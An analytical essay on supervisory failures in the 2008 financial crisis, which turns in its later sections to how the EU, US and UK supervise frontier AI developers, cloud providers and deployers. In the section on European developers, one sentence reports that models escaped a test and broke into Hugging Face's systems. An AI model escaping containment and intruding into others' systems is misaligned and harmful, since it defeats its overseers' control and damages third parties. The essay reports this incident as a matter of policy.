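Both tests also applied only to the broker-dealer, while the figure of 33 to 1 is for Bear's whole group, which had no SEC limit before 2004. High leverage was not new either. GAO found that Bear's ratio was above 28 to 1 in 1998, and that three of the other four groups had ratios of 28 to 1 or more at the end of that year, higher than in 2006.

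The Baseline Scenario accepts that the permitted ratio did not change, but considers this true "only in a very narrow sense", because net capital was what mattered for a broker-dealer and the rule did affect that. This is a better criticism. The SEC itself estimated that the new method cut deductions by 40 percent, and it expected firms to move the freed capital to affiliates that could earn more with it. It is harder to say how much extra risk the firms took as a result, since broker-dealers usually held more capital than the rules required.

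The SEC can also fairly be criticised for not setting a leverage limit when it began supervising the whole group. Banks had a cruder minimum, capital of 3 or 4 percent of total assets, which allows leverage of about 33 or 25 to 1. A similar limit would at least have left Bear no room to grow, and might have forced it to raise capital or sell assets.

### Why Cox closed the programme

Cox closed the programme on 26 September 2008, when no remaining firms needed it. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said he did so because "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the firms' freedom to withdraw had weakened the SEC's perceived mandate, and that the programme had been flawed from the beginning. He had been more positive that July, when he told a House committee that the SEC's efforts, including the programme, had "gone far" to adapt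 the existing system, according to ProPublica's *Flawed SEC Program Failed to Rein in Investment Banks*. At the same hearing he asked for statutory power to set capital and liquidity standards and to make a weak firm sell businesses.

The SEC's staff also thought that the right to withdraw made it harder to impose tougher rules. But a firm that left would lose its lower deductions, worth more than $1 billion on average by the SEC's estimate, and might have trouble in Europe again. A firm already short of capital could hardly afford to leave, and for the same reason the SEC could not expel a weak firm without making it weaker. The threat to leave was probably most useful to firms in good years, when they had capital to spare and the SEC could still have asked them to hold fewer mortgages.

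The lack of a statute was a real weakness, but Cox put too much of the blame on it. His reply to the auditors gave no example of a firm that had threatened to leave. The right to leave also does not explain why inspections went unfinished, or why staff who believed they could order Bear Stearns to raise capital did not do so.

### Was it worse than no supervision?

Without the programme, the SEC would have known much less about the parent companies and their unregulated affiliates, and would have had no liquidity standard for them. It would also have had less reason to demand changes after Bear Stearns collapsed.

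But in exchange for this access, the SEC relaxed the one capital rule it could enforce by law. The SEC also wanted to satisfy European regulators, who might otherwise have insisted on separate holding companies with their own capital. Supervision can be worse than none if it makes others less vigilant while the supervisor does little. The SEC came close to this when it completed no inspections in 18 months.

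The programme probably gave the SEC information it would otherwise have lacked, but it may have left the broker-dealers with less capital than they would have held without it. The SEC could have avoided much of that reduction by keeping the standard deductions and offering only the supervision that Europe wanted. By the SEC's own estimates, joining would still have been worth $8 million a year to each firm, though that is a small incentive for a Wall Street bank to accept a demanding supervisor.

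In 2010 Congress kept voluntary supervision as an option but moved it to the Fed. According to *Rescission of Supervised Investment Bank Holding Company Rules*, a securities firm that needs a group supervisor to satisfy foreign law can register with the Fed for supervision.

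## Whether divided supervision caused the failure

Before 2008, several American regulators had seen at least part of the danger in mortgages, swaps and short-term borrowing, but they did little about it. They may have lacked the authority to act, the information to see how serious the danger was, or the will to use their powers. Divided supervision could explain a lack of authority or information, because splitting the work among agencies splits both, but it is a poor explanation for a lack of will. The evidence suggests that regulators did lack authority over swaps, and that they could have obtained much of the information they were missing. In mortgage lending and at Citigroup, they had strong powers and used them late or hardly at all.

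### Early warnings about the gaps

Bowsher (1994), who ran GAO, warned Congress in *Financial Derivatives* about gaps in regulators' authority over derivatives dealers, 14 years before the crisis. He explained that 15 closely linked dealers did much of the American business in privately traded derivatives. If one of them suddenly failed, the others could run short of cash and taxpayers might have to pay for a rescue. Bank supervisors had authority over everything a banking group did in this market. The SEC had only limited authority over the derivatives affiliates of securities firms, and insurers' affiliates faced limited state regulation and no federal oversight. Insurers' derivatives business was also growing fastest, doubling between 1990 and 1992 while that of banks grew by 41 percent.

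Bowsher asked Congress to regulate the safety and soundness of every major dealer, starting with these affiliates, which included AIG Financial Products. Congress did not act. GAO's follow-up notes to *Financial Derivatives* (1994) explain that six large securities firms had agreed to a voluntary scheme, and that no "major market catastrophe" had made the matter urgent. The scheme did not cover insurers' affiliates.

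In October 2004 GAO reported that no agency was responsible for analysing or planning for risks to the whole financial system. The President's Working Group shared information during crises but did not routinely look for risks that crossed markets. GAO suggested that Congress consider merging agencies or creating a small new one to oversee the largest international firms, but Congress did neither before the crisis.

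The Treasury Department made a similar complaint about systemic risk in its plan of March 2008, although the plan had begun a year earlier as a study of how to keep American finance competitive. Hamilton (2008), in *Treasury Proposes Massive Overhaul of US Financial Services Regulation*, reports that the plan would make the Fed the regulator for market stability. The Treasury also pointed to a gap in the supervision of mortgage lending. Brokers and lenders with no federal supervisor had made more than half of all subprime loans, and there was some debate about which agencies oversaw the affiliates of insured banks.

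Treasury secretary Henry Paulson said the plan was not a response to conditions at the time and that most of it would have to wait until markets had calmed, according to Mondaq's *Blueprint to Modernize the US Financial Regulatory Structure*. The Consumer Federation of America objected in its *Response to the Department of the Treasury's Blueprint* (2008) that the plan ignored the underlying causes of ineffective regulation.

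GAO's warnings are good evidence that the gaps were real, because GAO gave them before anyone knew the outcome, but they are weaker evidence that filling the gaps would have prevented the failure. GAO said in its 2004 report that an agency's structure probably mattered less than its independence, the clarity of its objectives and the skill of its staff.

The CFTC is the best example for the view that regulators failed because they lacked authority. It asked in 1998 whether swaps needed more regulation, and two years later it lost most of its power over them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission argued that regulators who lacked authority "could have sought it". That criticism is fair to the SEC, whose chairman asked for statutory power over investment banks only in July 2008, but not to the CFTC. Other agencies had also seen the CFTC lose power after it raised the subject.

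### What regulators did not know

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the officials best placed to watch the markets did not have "a clear grasp" of the financial system. When Bear Stearns hedge funds full of mortgage securities collapsed in June 2007, the prevailing view among Federal Reserve officials was that the funds were "relatively unique", although many other funds were exposed to the same risks. That summer, Fed chairman Ben Bernanke and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson both said publicly that the trouble in subprime mortgages would be contained. In August 2008, a month before Lehman failed, the New York Fed was still trying to find out who was exposed to Lehman through its derivatives contracts.

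Divided supervision made this kind of ignorance more likely. Suppose Lehman owes $500 million to each of ten firms, and each firm has a different supervisor. Each supervisor sees a modest exposure to one large trading partner. Only someone with all ten sets of figures can see that Lehman owes the ten firms $5 billion.

But regulators had turned down a chance to collect such figures. In 1994 GAO recommended a central, up-to-date store of information on derivatives dealers, including how much of each dealer's business depended on a few trading partners. The regulators improved the data they collected individually but rejected the central store, saying that they shared information informally when they needed it and that a useful central store would be unnecessarily expensive. At least in the 1990s, they did not cite a lack of legal power as a reason.

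Information also went unshared within agencies. The Federal Reserve's *New York Operations Review* (2005), a draft internal assessment, recorded that the New York Fed had historically shared information only on a "need to know" basis. Many of its supervisory teams kept documents on drives that other teams could not open. The OCC could read the Fed's documents on a shared system but did not post its own there, which made New York Fed staff reluctant to post theirs promptly. Merging the two agencies might have solved the problem of sharing between them, but it would not have made the New York Fed's own teams share their files with each other.

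### A backlog cleared without a new law

In 2005 the New York Fed got dealers to address a backlog of unconfirmed trades in the swap market, although no agency had authority over the market itself. Trading in credit default swaps and similar contracts had grown faster than dealers could process the paperwork. Large dealers' average weekly volume rose from 644 trades to 1,450 in about a year, and staff still confirmed many of them by hand. By September 2005 the 14 largest dealers had more than 150,000 trades not formally confirmed with the other party.

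An unconfirmed trade can hide a mistake. If a bank records buying $10 million of protection and the dealer records $1 million, neither may notice until the borrower defaults and the bank asks for ten times what the dealer expects to pay. Some customers made matters worse by transferring their side of a swap to someone else without telling the dealer. No dealer could stop these transfers alone, presumably because customers would have moved to a less strict competitor.

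Bank supervisors had known about backlogs at individual banks since late 2003, and the SEC had been generally aware of them since late 2004. But GAO's *Credit Derivatives* (2007) found that no regulator oversaw all the dealers or knew how large the total backlog was. In September 2005 the New York Fed brought together American and foreign regulators, who told the 14 dealers to solve the problem together. The dealers automated more of their confirmations, made customers ask for consent before transferring a swap, and gave regulators combined figures. By October 2006 they had cut trades unconfirmed for more than 30 days by 94 percent, to about 5,500.

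So regulators with divided powers could obtain market-wide data and change the behaviour of a whole market, once one of them took the lead. But this was an easy case, because the dealers needed accurate records for their own protection and lost no profitable business by improving their paperwork. An order to sell fewer swaps would have met much more resistance. The new data covered backlogs and other operational matters, so regulators could not have used it to see who had sold the most protection on mortgage securities.

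### The Fed's power over mortgage lenders

The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that regulators had "ample power in many arenas" and chose not to use it. Its prime example was the Fed's failure to set standards for mortgage lending.

The Fed's power came from the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994, which restricted the most expensive refinancing and home improvement loans. According to Federal Reserve History's *Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994* (2024), the Fed could adjust the definition of a high-cost loan, and Congress directed it to ban practices it found unfair, deceptive or abusive. The Act applied to all mortgage lenders, including the independent companies that no federal agency routinely examined, so in this area at least, one agency could write rules for the whole market.

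The original restrictions covered loans with an interest rate at least 10 percentage points above that on comparable Treasury bonds, or with very high fees. In December 2001 the Fed lowered the threshold to 8 points, the minimum the Act allowed. If Treasury bonds paid 4.5 percent, the restrictions applied at 12.5 percent, so a subprime lender charging 8 percent could ignore them. The Fed had expected the change to raise coverage from 9 to 26 percent of subprime loans, according to National Mortgage News' *Gramlich Explains Fed HOEPA Move*. In 2005, when about a fifth of new mortgages were subprime, the restrictions covered only about 36,000 loans, less than half of 1 percent of the year's refinancing and home improvement loans.

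Congress had limited how far the Fed could lower the threshold, but the Fed could ban unfair practices regardless of the threshold. In July 2008 it used that power to write a rule meant to cover the entire subprime market. The rule required lenders to check that a borrower could afford the highest payment due in the first seven years. If a loan cost $1,300 a month for two years and $1,700 after that, the lender had to check that the borrower could pay $1,700. The Fed did not need a new law to write this rule, but the subprime market had already shrunk a great deal by the time the Fed acted.

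Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed until 2006, later defended its record. He and other officials had doubted that new rules would work without regular examinations, which the main subprime lenders did not undergo. They had also worried about cutting off credit to people who had always struggled to get it. Edward Gramlich, a Fed governor, gave the example of a balloon payment, which can suit a young family whose income is rising but ruin one whose income is not. Officials expected dishonest lenders to get around any list of banned practices, so they preferred to pursue individual cases and give guidance to the banks they supervised.

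The point about examinations is partly about authority, and it has some force. But one part of the 2001 rule suggests that the Fed could change lenders' behaviour without examining them. Some lenders had been selling borrowers credit insurance with the whole premium due at the start, a cost that did not count towards the threshold. The rule counted it, and lenders largely stopped selling the product, a result Gramlich called "a very striking success".

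The worry about cutting off credit was reasonable in 2001. It was harder to justify by 2005, when subprime lending had become a large business and consumer groups were still reporting abuses to the Fed, many of them through its advisory council. Bernanke had shared many of his colleagues' doubts about using the Act, but he later concluded that it was "probably the best method then available" for dealing with unsafe mortgages.

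"Chose not to use it" seems too simple, because the commission also found that senior officials had not recognised that a fall in house prices could threaten the whole financial system. An official who expects risky loans to do little harm, and a ban to do borrowers real harm, may decide against the ban without lacking courage. Some of what the commission called a failure of will was therefore a failure of judgement. Either way, the Fed had the legal power it needed, and dividing supervision among agencies had not taken it away.

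### Two supervisors at Citigroup

Citigroup is a good test of whether supervisors failed because they lacked authority, since its supervisors had nearly all the powers American law could give them. The Fed supervised the whole group and the OCC supervised its main bank. Both kept examiners there full time, and the OCC (2010) says its examiners covered credit, liquidity and market risk, among others. Citigroup still wrote off more than $130 billion on loans and investments between mid-2007 and the end of 2009. According to Wilmarth's *Citigroup*, it received $45 billion of new government capital and $500 billion of guarantees and other help, the most of any bank.

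The supervisors had shown that they could restrain Citigroup. In 2005, after scandals that included its dealings with Enron, they barred it from large acquisitions until it improved its legal compliance and risk management. Citigroup concentrated on expanding its existing businesses until the supervisors lifted the ban in 2006, then quickly bought several firms. Wilmarth thinks the ban was the only meaningful constraint that regulators imposed on Citigroup before it nearly collapsed. They did nothing comparable about its mortgage securities or the conduits it had promised to support.

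The New York Fed's Citigroup team also had too few people for consistent day-to-day supervision, Federal Reserve reviewers found in May 2005. Inquiries into compliance and governance took up much of the team's time. The reviewers warned that the shortage could make supervisors slow to react to new risks, and urged managers, who were already hiring, to fill the gaps as soon as possible. Greenspan later said that Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed, had never called to ask for more resources, according to ProPublica's *The Call Geithner Didn’t Make*.

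The OCC had noticed at least one important weakness in time. In a letter to Citigroup dated 14 February, the OCC (2008) recalled that it had lowered the main bank's capital rating for the end of 2006, mainly because its capital had fallen relative to its total assets. But it had lowered the rating only to 2, which still meant satisfactory capital. The rest of the letter was much harsher. CJR's *Bloomberg Reveals Citi's Deceptive Reporting* (2011) quotes the letter's findings that risk management "had insufficient authority" and that the board "had no effective oversight role". By the time the OCC sent the letter, Citigroup had lost $9.8 billion in a single quarter.

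A report that the New York Fed commissioned in 2009 helps explain why examiners had not pushed harder. CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) quotes its finding that many examiners were "reluctant to press changes" on banks. Examiners said it was demoralising when a bank complained about them and their managers did not back them up. Geithner told the commission that regulators had not done enough at Citigroup "with the authority we had".

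A single supervisor might have shared files better than the Fed and the OCC did, but it would still have needed enough examiners and managers willing to support them. Citigroup's two supervisors also already had the power to make the company hold more capital.

### A crisis in many countries

Three of the commission's Republican appointees, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, thought the majority had paid too little attention to the rest of the world. In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, they point out that Britain, Spain, Ireland, France and Australia also had housing bubbles, some bigger than the American one. Large financial firms failed in several European countries, in many cases under stricter regulation than in the United States. Investors were accepting unusually low returns for risk on commercial property and company debt as well as on home loans. So the three look for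 causes that America and Europe had in common.

The commissioners' main explanation is an abundance of cheap credit from abroad. China, other large developing countries and oil exporters saved more than they invested at home and lent the difference to America and Europe. The commissioners quote Bernanke's calculation that differences in these capital flows explain about 31 percent of the variation in house price growth across countries from 2001 to 2006. That is a substantial share, but it leaves more than two-thirds unexplained.

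They accept that ineffective supervision contributed to Countrywide's irresponsible lending and to AIG's failure, and reject only the idea that something unique to American regulation could be the main cause of failures in so many countries. They ask why banks also failed in Denmark and Switzerland if the financial industry's influence in Washington was an essential cause.

This is a strong objection to blaming the whole crisis on divided supervision in the US. It is weaker against the claim that regulators lacked the will to act, because European supervisors may have had the same faith in markets and the same reluctance to challenge profitable banks. Cheap credit also does not explain why some firms failed and others survived. Supervisors could have required banks to hold more capital while credit was cheap, even though they had no control over how much China saved.

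International comparison also offers a rough test of whether unified supervision works better.

| Country | Who supervised financial firms | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | One agency for banks, securities firms and insurers | A run on Northern Rock in 2007 and rescues of larger banks in 2008 |
| Ireland | One regulator, within the central bank's organisation | The state guaranteed the main banks in 2008 and later had to take over or recapitalise most of them |
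| Germany | One agency, which shared some work with the central bank | Several banks failed or needed rescue |
| Netherlands | The central bank for soundness, another agency for conduct | Large firms needed rescue |
| Australia | One agency for soundness, another for conduct | No large bank failed |
| Canada | One federal agency for banks and many insurers, with provinces regulating securities | No large bank failed |

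Northern Rock is the clearest example of such a failure under a single regulator. The British mortgage lender relied heavily on the money markets for funding. When those markets froze in August 2007, it had to ask the Bank of England for help, and in September its depositors queued to withdraw their savings. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) had full responsibility for the bank's soundness, so the weakness had not fallen between two regulators. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008. A month later, the US Treasury Department's plan still cited the British system as one of its models and noted that many people thought it had made Britain more competitive.

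In Britain, however, the FSA, the Bank of England and the finance ministry shared responsibility for financial stability. The British case therefore shows how a single supervisor of firms performed, but not how a single agency in charge of systemic risk would have performed.

Comparing the Netherlands and Australia is more revealing, because they divided supervision in nearly the same way but had very different results. Spain is a mixed case, because its banks had stayed out of conduits but it still had a housing bubble and large bank failures.

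A few cases can disprove the claim that a single regulator is enough to keep banks safe, but they cannot measure how much regulatory structure matters. The same international shock hit Britain, Ireland and Germany, so their apparent failures of unified supervision are much weaker evidence than three independent cases would be. The countries also differed in how their banks raised money, how many foreign securities they bought and how well their exports held up. Australia and Canada may have had better supervisors, more cautious banks or better luck, and this comparison cannot separate those possibilities.

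### Wallison's case against housing policy

Peter Wallison, the fourth Republican appointee, denied that swaps had contributed much to the crisis and blamed the government's efforts to expand home ownership. According to the encyclopaedia article *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, he argued that government programmes required Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to make mortgages easier to get for people on low and moderate incomes, so the two companies had to accept weaker loans. Because they dominated the market, other lenders adopted their standards, and private lenders moved on to even riskier borrowers. On this account, regulators could have done little because the government was encouraging the loans.

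The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's majority agreed that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a "deeply flawed business model" and had increased their purchases of risky mortgages just as the market was peaking. But it found that they had followed Wall Street into this lending, and had never bought a majority of the subprime securities that private firms issued. It also found that, among borrowers with similarly low credit scores, those whose loans Fannie and Freddie had bought or guaranteed were much less likely to be seriously behind on payments than those whose loans private firms had securitised. The securities that the two companies guaranteed largely kept their value, and so did not cause the big losses at other firms.

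The majority also examined the Community Reinvestment Act, which requires banks to lend in the poorer neighbourhoods where they take deposits. Loans made under the Act were half as likely to default as similar loans made in the same neighbourhoods by independent lenders not covered by the Act. This makes it hard to argue that government pressure produced the worst loans.

Wallison could reply that government policy lowered standards throughout the market, including at lenders that no programme covered, so comparing loans from different lenders would miss part of the effect. But his account does not easily explain housing bubbles in countries that had no Fannie Mae. Hennessey and colleagues, fellow Republican appointees, agree that poorly designed housing policy contributed to bad mortgages but say it is not a sufficient explanation on its own. Even if Wallison is right about where the bad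 loans came from, regulators could have limited how many of them banks held and how much banks borrowed to buy them.

### The case for overlapping supervisors

Merging agencies could close the gaps between them, but it would also remove overlap, which can be useful because one supervisor may catch what another misses. Suppose each of two agencies has a 30 percent chance of missing a serious problem at a bank. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 9 percent chance that both will miss it. If they rely on the same reports from the bank and make the same assumptions about house prices, that chance could be close to 30 percent.

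In 2004, GAO reported a related argument that competition between specialised agencies may encourage new ideas and vigilance. The drawback is that a large financial group can move a business to whichever of its companies has the weakest oversight.

The American record gives some support to both sides. Second agencies noticed important problems. The FDIC saw more danger at Washington Mutual than the OTS did, Texas regulators warned the OTS about AIG's securities lending, and New York Fed analysts worried more about AIG's cash than the OTS did. But their warnings did not prevent the damage, because the agencies that gave them could not act or preferred not to, and the OTS did little in response. At Citigroup, two powerful supervisors overlapped for years and neither forced the bank to hold enough capital.

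Overlap therefore seems most useful when the second supervisor has its own access to the firm and can act without the first one's agreement. It does little to address a risk that no agency is responsible for.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act*, Congress concluded in 2010 that regulators had needed both more authority and more information, so it set capital rules for swap dealers and required firms to report all swap trades. It also moved the Fed's mortgage powers to a new consumer protection agency. Congress left supervision divided, however, and relied on a new council to watch for systemic risk. Mondaq's *GAO Calls on Congress to Rationalize Financial Regulatory Structure* reports that GAO later asked Congress to consider whether the council had enough authority to do this.

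## Who supervises developers, cloud providers and deployers of frontier AI

The council that Congress created in 2010 has a legal duty to watch for risks to the whole financial system. In December 2026 no federal statute gave any American body the same duty for frontier AI. The European Union had come closer, with an office that supervised the most capable models. Britain had a testing institute with no power to compel anyone. In all three places, the body that knew most about a model had little authority over the data centres that ran the model or over most of the firms that used it.

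### What counts as frontier AI

The newest versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini are clearly frontier models, but laws usually define the category more exactly, by how much computing the developer used in training. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* gives California's thresholds as 10^26 calculations and $500 million of annual revenue, though developers with less revenue still have some duties.

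The EU's AI Act applies its strictest model rules to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and does not use the word "frontier". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if it was trained with more than 10^25 calculations. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 calculations would therefore exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. Computing is also a rough measure of danger, because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, uses a definition based on what a model can do rather than on computing. That definition, given in MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026), covers advanced models that can materially affect cyberattacks or the defence against them.

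Three kinds of firm bring a frontier AI model to its users. The developer trains it, the cloud provider supplies the computing it runs on, and the deployer puts it to use. If a hospital summarises patients' records with an OpenAI model that runs in Microsoft's data centres, OpenAI is the developer, Microsoft the cloud provider and the hospital the deployer. (EU law calls the developer a "provider", which is easy to confuse with a cloud provider.) Google, Amazon and Microsoft fill all three roles. Google, for example, trains Gemini, rents out computing and builds its models into its search engine. Anthropic and OpenAI train models and offer them to the public as chatbots, but they rent much of their computing from others.

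| | Developer | Cloud provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office, part of the European Commission | National cybersecurity authorities; financial supervisors, if banks depend heavily on the provider | Mostly national authorities |
| United States | California and a few other states; federal testing is voluntary | No general supervisor; bank agencies for services to banks | The agency for the deployer's industry |
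| United Kingdom | No regulator; the AI Security Institute tests by agreement | Data protection regulator; financial regulators, if the Treasury designates the provider | The regulator for the deployer's industry |

### Developers in Europe

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers over developers. Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, and the AI Office could enforce them from 2 August 2026. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and order the developer to correct problems or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

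The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that these powers apply to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. But the AI Office can only take a model off the European market. It cannot stop an American company from training a model in Texas or using it internally.

The AI Office has started to use its powers, sending developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). It is more doubtful that the Office can check the answers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, for a market that includes every large developer in the world.

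In July, before the enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

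### Developers in the United States

The federal government tests frontier models but does not license them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for dangers such as helping users carry out cyberattacks. Developers take part voluntarily, and CAISI cannot demand access to a model, fine its developer or delay its release.

The White House has also relied on companies' consent. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented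 the accord as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed that by 31 December each would set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that further deadlines in January cover standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. An outside auditor may still find problems that a company's own staff would miss or keep quiet about. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord gives nobody the power to act on what the auditor finds.

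American developers' binding duties come mainly from state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. According to the National Law Review, every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This duty matters because staff often use a model long before the public can.

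The public will see little of this information. CalMatters (2025) reported that the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The legislature and the governor can see them, but the reports may omit details that a company calls trade secrets. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a summary report. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 does not let anyone in California order a developer to stop training a model or withdraw it.

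That may change. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, including a requirement for a "kill switch" to shut a model down. In 2024 he had vetoed a bill with the same requirement (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets up an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, the successor to the insurance department that once ruled on credit default swaps.

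In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and California was still implementing SB 53 in November 2026. That month Ziosi argued in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's choices would affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

### Developers in Britain

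The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested many frontier models before and after release. Like CAISI, it depends on developers for access. It has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release, and Britain has no general AI law that gives anyone else this power. An institute without such powers may get close technical cooperation more easily, because developers risk less by showing it a problem, but they can also refuse to cooperate.

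### Cloud providers

Cloud providers in the EU must follow two sets of rules, neither of which is about AI. Under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, they must manage risks to their systems and report serious incidents to a national authority, with a first warning within 24 hours. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, EU financial supervisors oversee technology companies that banks and insurers depend on. The supervisors' first list of these companies, in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

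The supervisors can demand information from these companies, inspect them and recommend changes. They cannot shut a cloud provider down, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using it.

Both sets of rules are meant to keep the service secure and running. Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips from a cloud provider and trains a model that can break into power stations. If the data centre stays online and nobody steals anything from it, the cloud provider has probably complied with both. The provider may know how much computing the customer is using, but neither set of rules requires it to ask what the customer is training.

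No US agency supervises cloud providers as such. A 1962 law lets federal bank agencies examine the services that a technology company performs for a bank. The Commerce Department can keep computing power from particular countries by controlling exports of the advanced chips used in AI data centres, but these controls do little about what American customers train on chips in the United States.

Of the three largest American cloud companies, only Google signed the White House accord. Amazon and Microsoft are missing from the list of signers in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, although both train their own models and run other developers' models for thousands of customers. Google's commitments cover the safety of its own models, but not what other developers train in its data centres.

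Britain's version of DORA is the critical third parties regime, which Parliament created in 2023. The Treasury can designate a company whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators can then demand information from the company, give it directions and, in serious cases, bar it from serving financial firms. The data protection regulator oversees the security of cloud services in general. As in the EU, these bodies are responsible for the service's reliability and only indirectly for what the models running on it do.

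### Deployers

A deployer usually answers to the agency that already regulated its business. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates diagnostic software, the road safety agency can order a recall of self-driving cars, and bank supervisors can tell a bank to stop using an unsafe system. British regulators work similarly. These agencies know their industries, and many can order a halt. But an agency that makes one hospital stop using a faulty model has no authority to make the developer fix it, or to tell a law firm to stop using it.

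The EU has added rules specific to AI through its AI Act. National authorities supervise most deployed systems and can order a dangerous one off the market. The Act's main duties for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July, postponed them (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as machinery.

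National governments may need the extra time. The deadline for telling the Commission which authority would be their contact point was August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight member states had done so. Some of the Act's other rules already apply. Since August 2026 deployers have had to tell people when they use emotion recognition or publish deepfakes, and since 2 December the Omnibus has banned systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

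The Omnibus also moved some supervision from national authorities to the EU's AI Office. According to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office is now the only supervisor of a system if the same company developed both the system and its underlying model. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists exceptions that stay with national authorities, namely systems built into certain regulated products and those used by courts, police, border guards and financial institutions. The table shows who supervises three tools built on the same Google model.

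| Tool | Supervisor of the model | Supervisor of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Google builds a tool that ranks job applicants | AI Office | AI Office |
| A software company builds the same tool on Google's model | AI Office | National authority |
| A bank uses a Google tool to decide who gets a loan | AI Office | National financial supervisor |

The change makes sense for the first tool, because one office can look at the model and the product together. For the second, an applicant who suffers discrimination may not know whether the fault lies in the model or in what the software company did with it. Two authorities have to work that out. For the third, a financial supervisor must judge the tool without supervising its most important component.

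### Who has to consider the whole chain

The EU's AI Act comes closest to making one body responsible for supervising developers, cloud providers and deployers. It uses "systemic risk" more broadly than financial regulators do, to mean serious harm from highly capable models that can spread "at scale across the value chain". Developers must assess and reduce that risk, and the AI Office checks that they do. The Office can therefore ask what would happen if thousands of deployers relied on the same flawed model. But it has no authority over cloud providers and only limited authority over deployers.

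California's law also covers large-scale harm, but it defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. If one flaw in a model cost 20,000 small firms $100,000 each, the total would be $2 billion. That would meet the definition only if a court treated the losses as a single incident.

Two international financial authorities issued warnings about frontier AI in 2026. The first, the European Systemic Risk Board's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), came out in July and said that these models might make cyberattacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. The Board had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. It asked supervisors to take the risk into account in their work.

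The second warning came from the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 crisis to coordinate financial authorities. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, who also runs the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in August. He called cyber risk the most immediate concern. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reported that he thought the financial system's dependence on "highly concentrated third-party service providers" made a system-wide disruption more likely. If 40 banks use the same cloud provider, one attack on it could interrupt all 40. Bailey wanted financial firms to be able to rebuild their most important systems from nothing after an attack.

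According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), Bailey was also concerned that AI companies and large cloud providers increasingly invest in each other, which could carry a shock from one market to another. Suppose a cloud provider owns $20 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer pays it $10 billion a year for computing. If the developer gets into trouble, the cloud provider loses money on the shares and may also lose one of its largest customers. It might then cut its own spending, which would hurt the firms that build its data centres and whoever lent them money.

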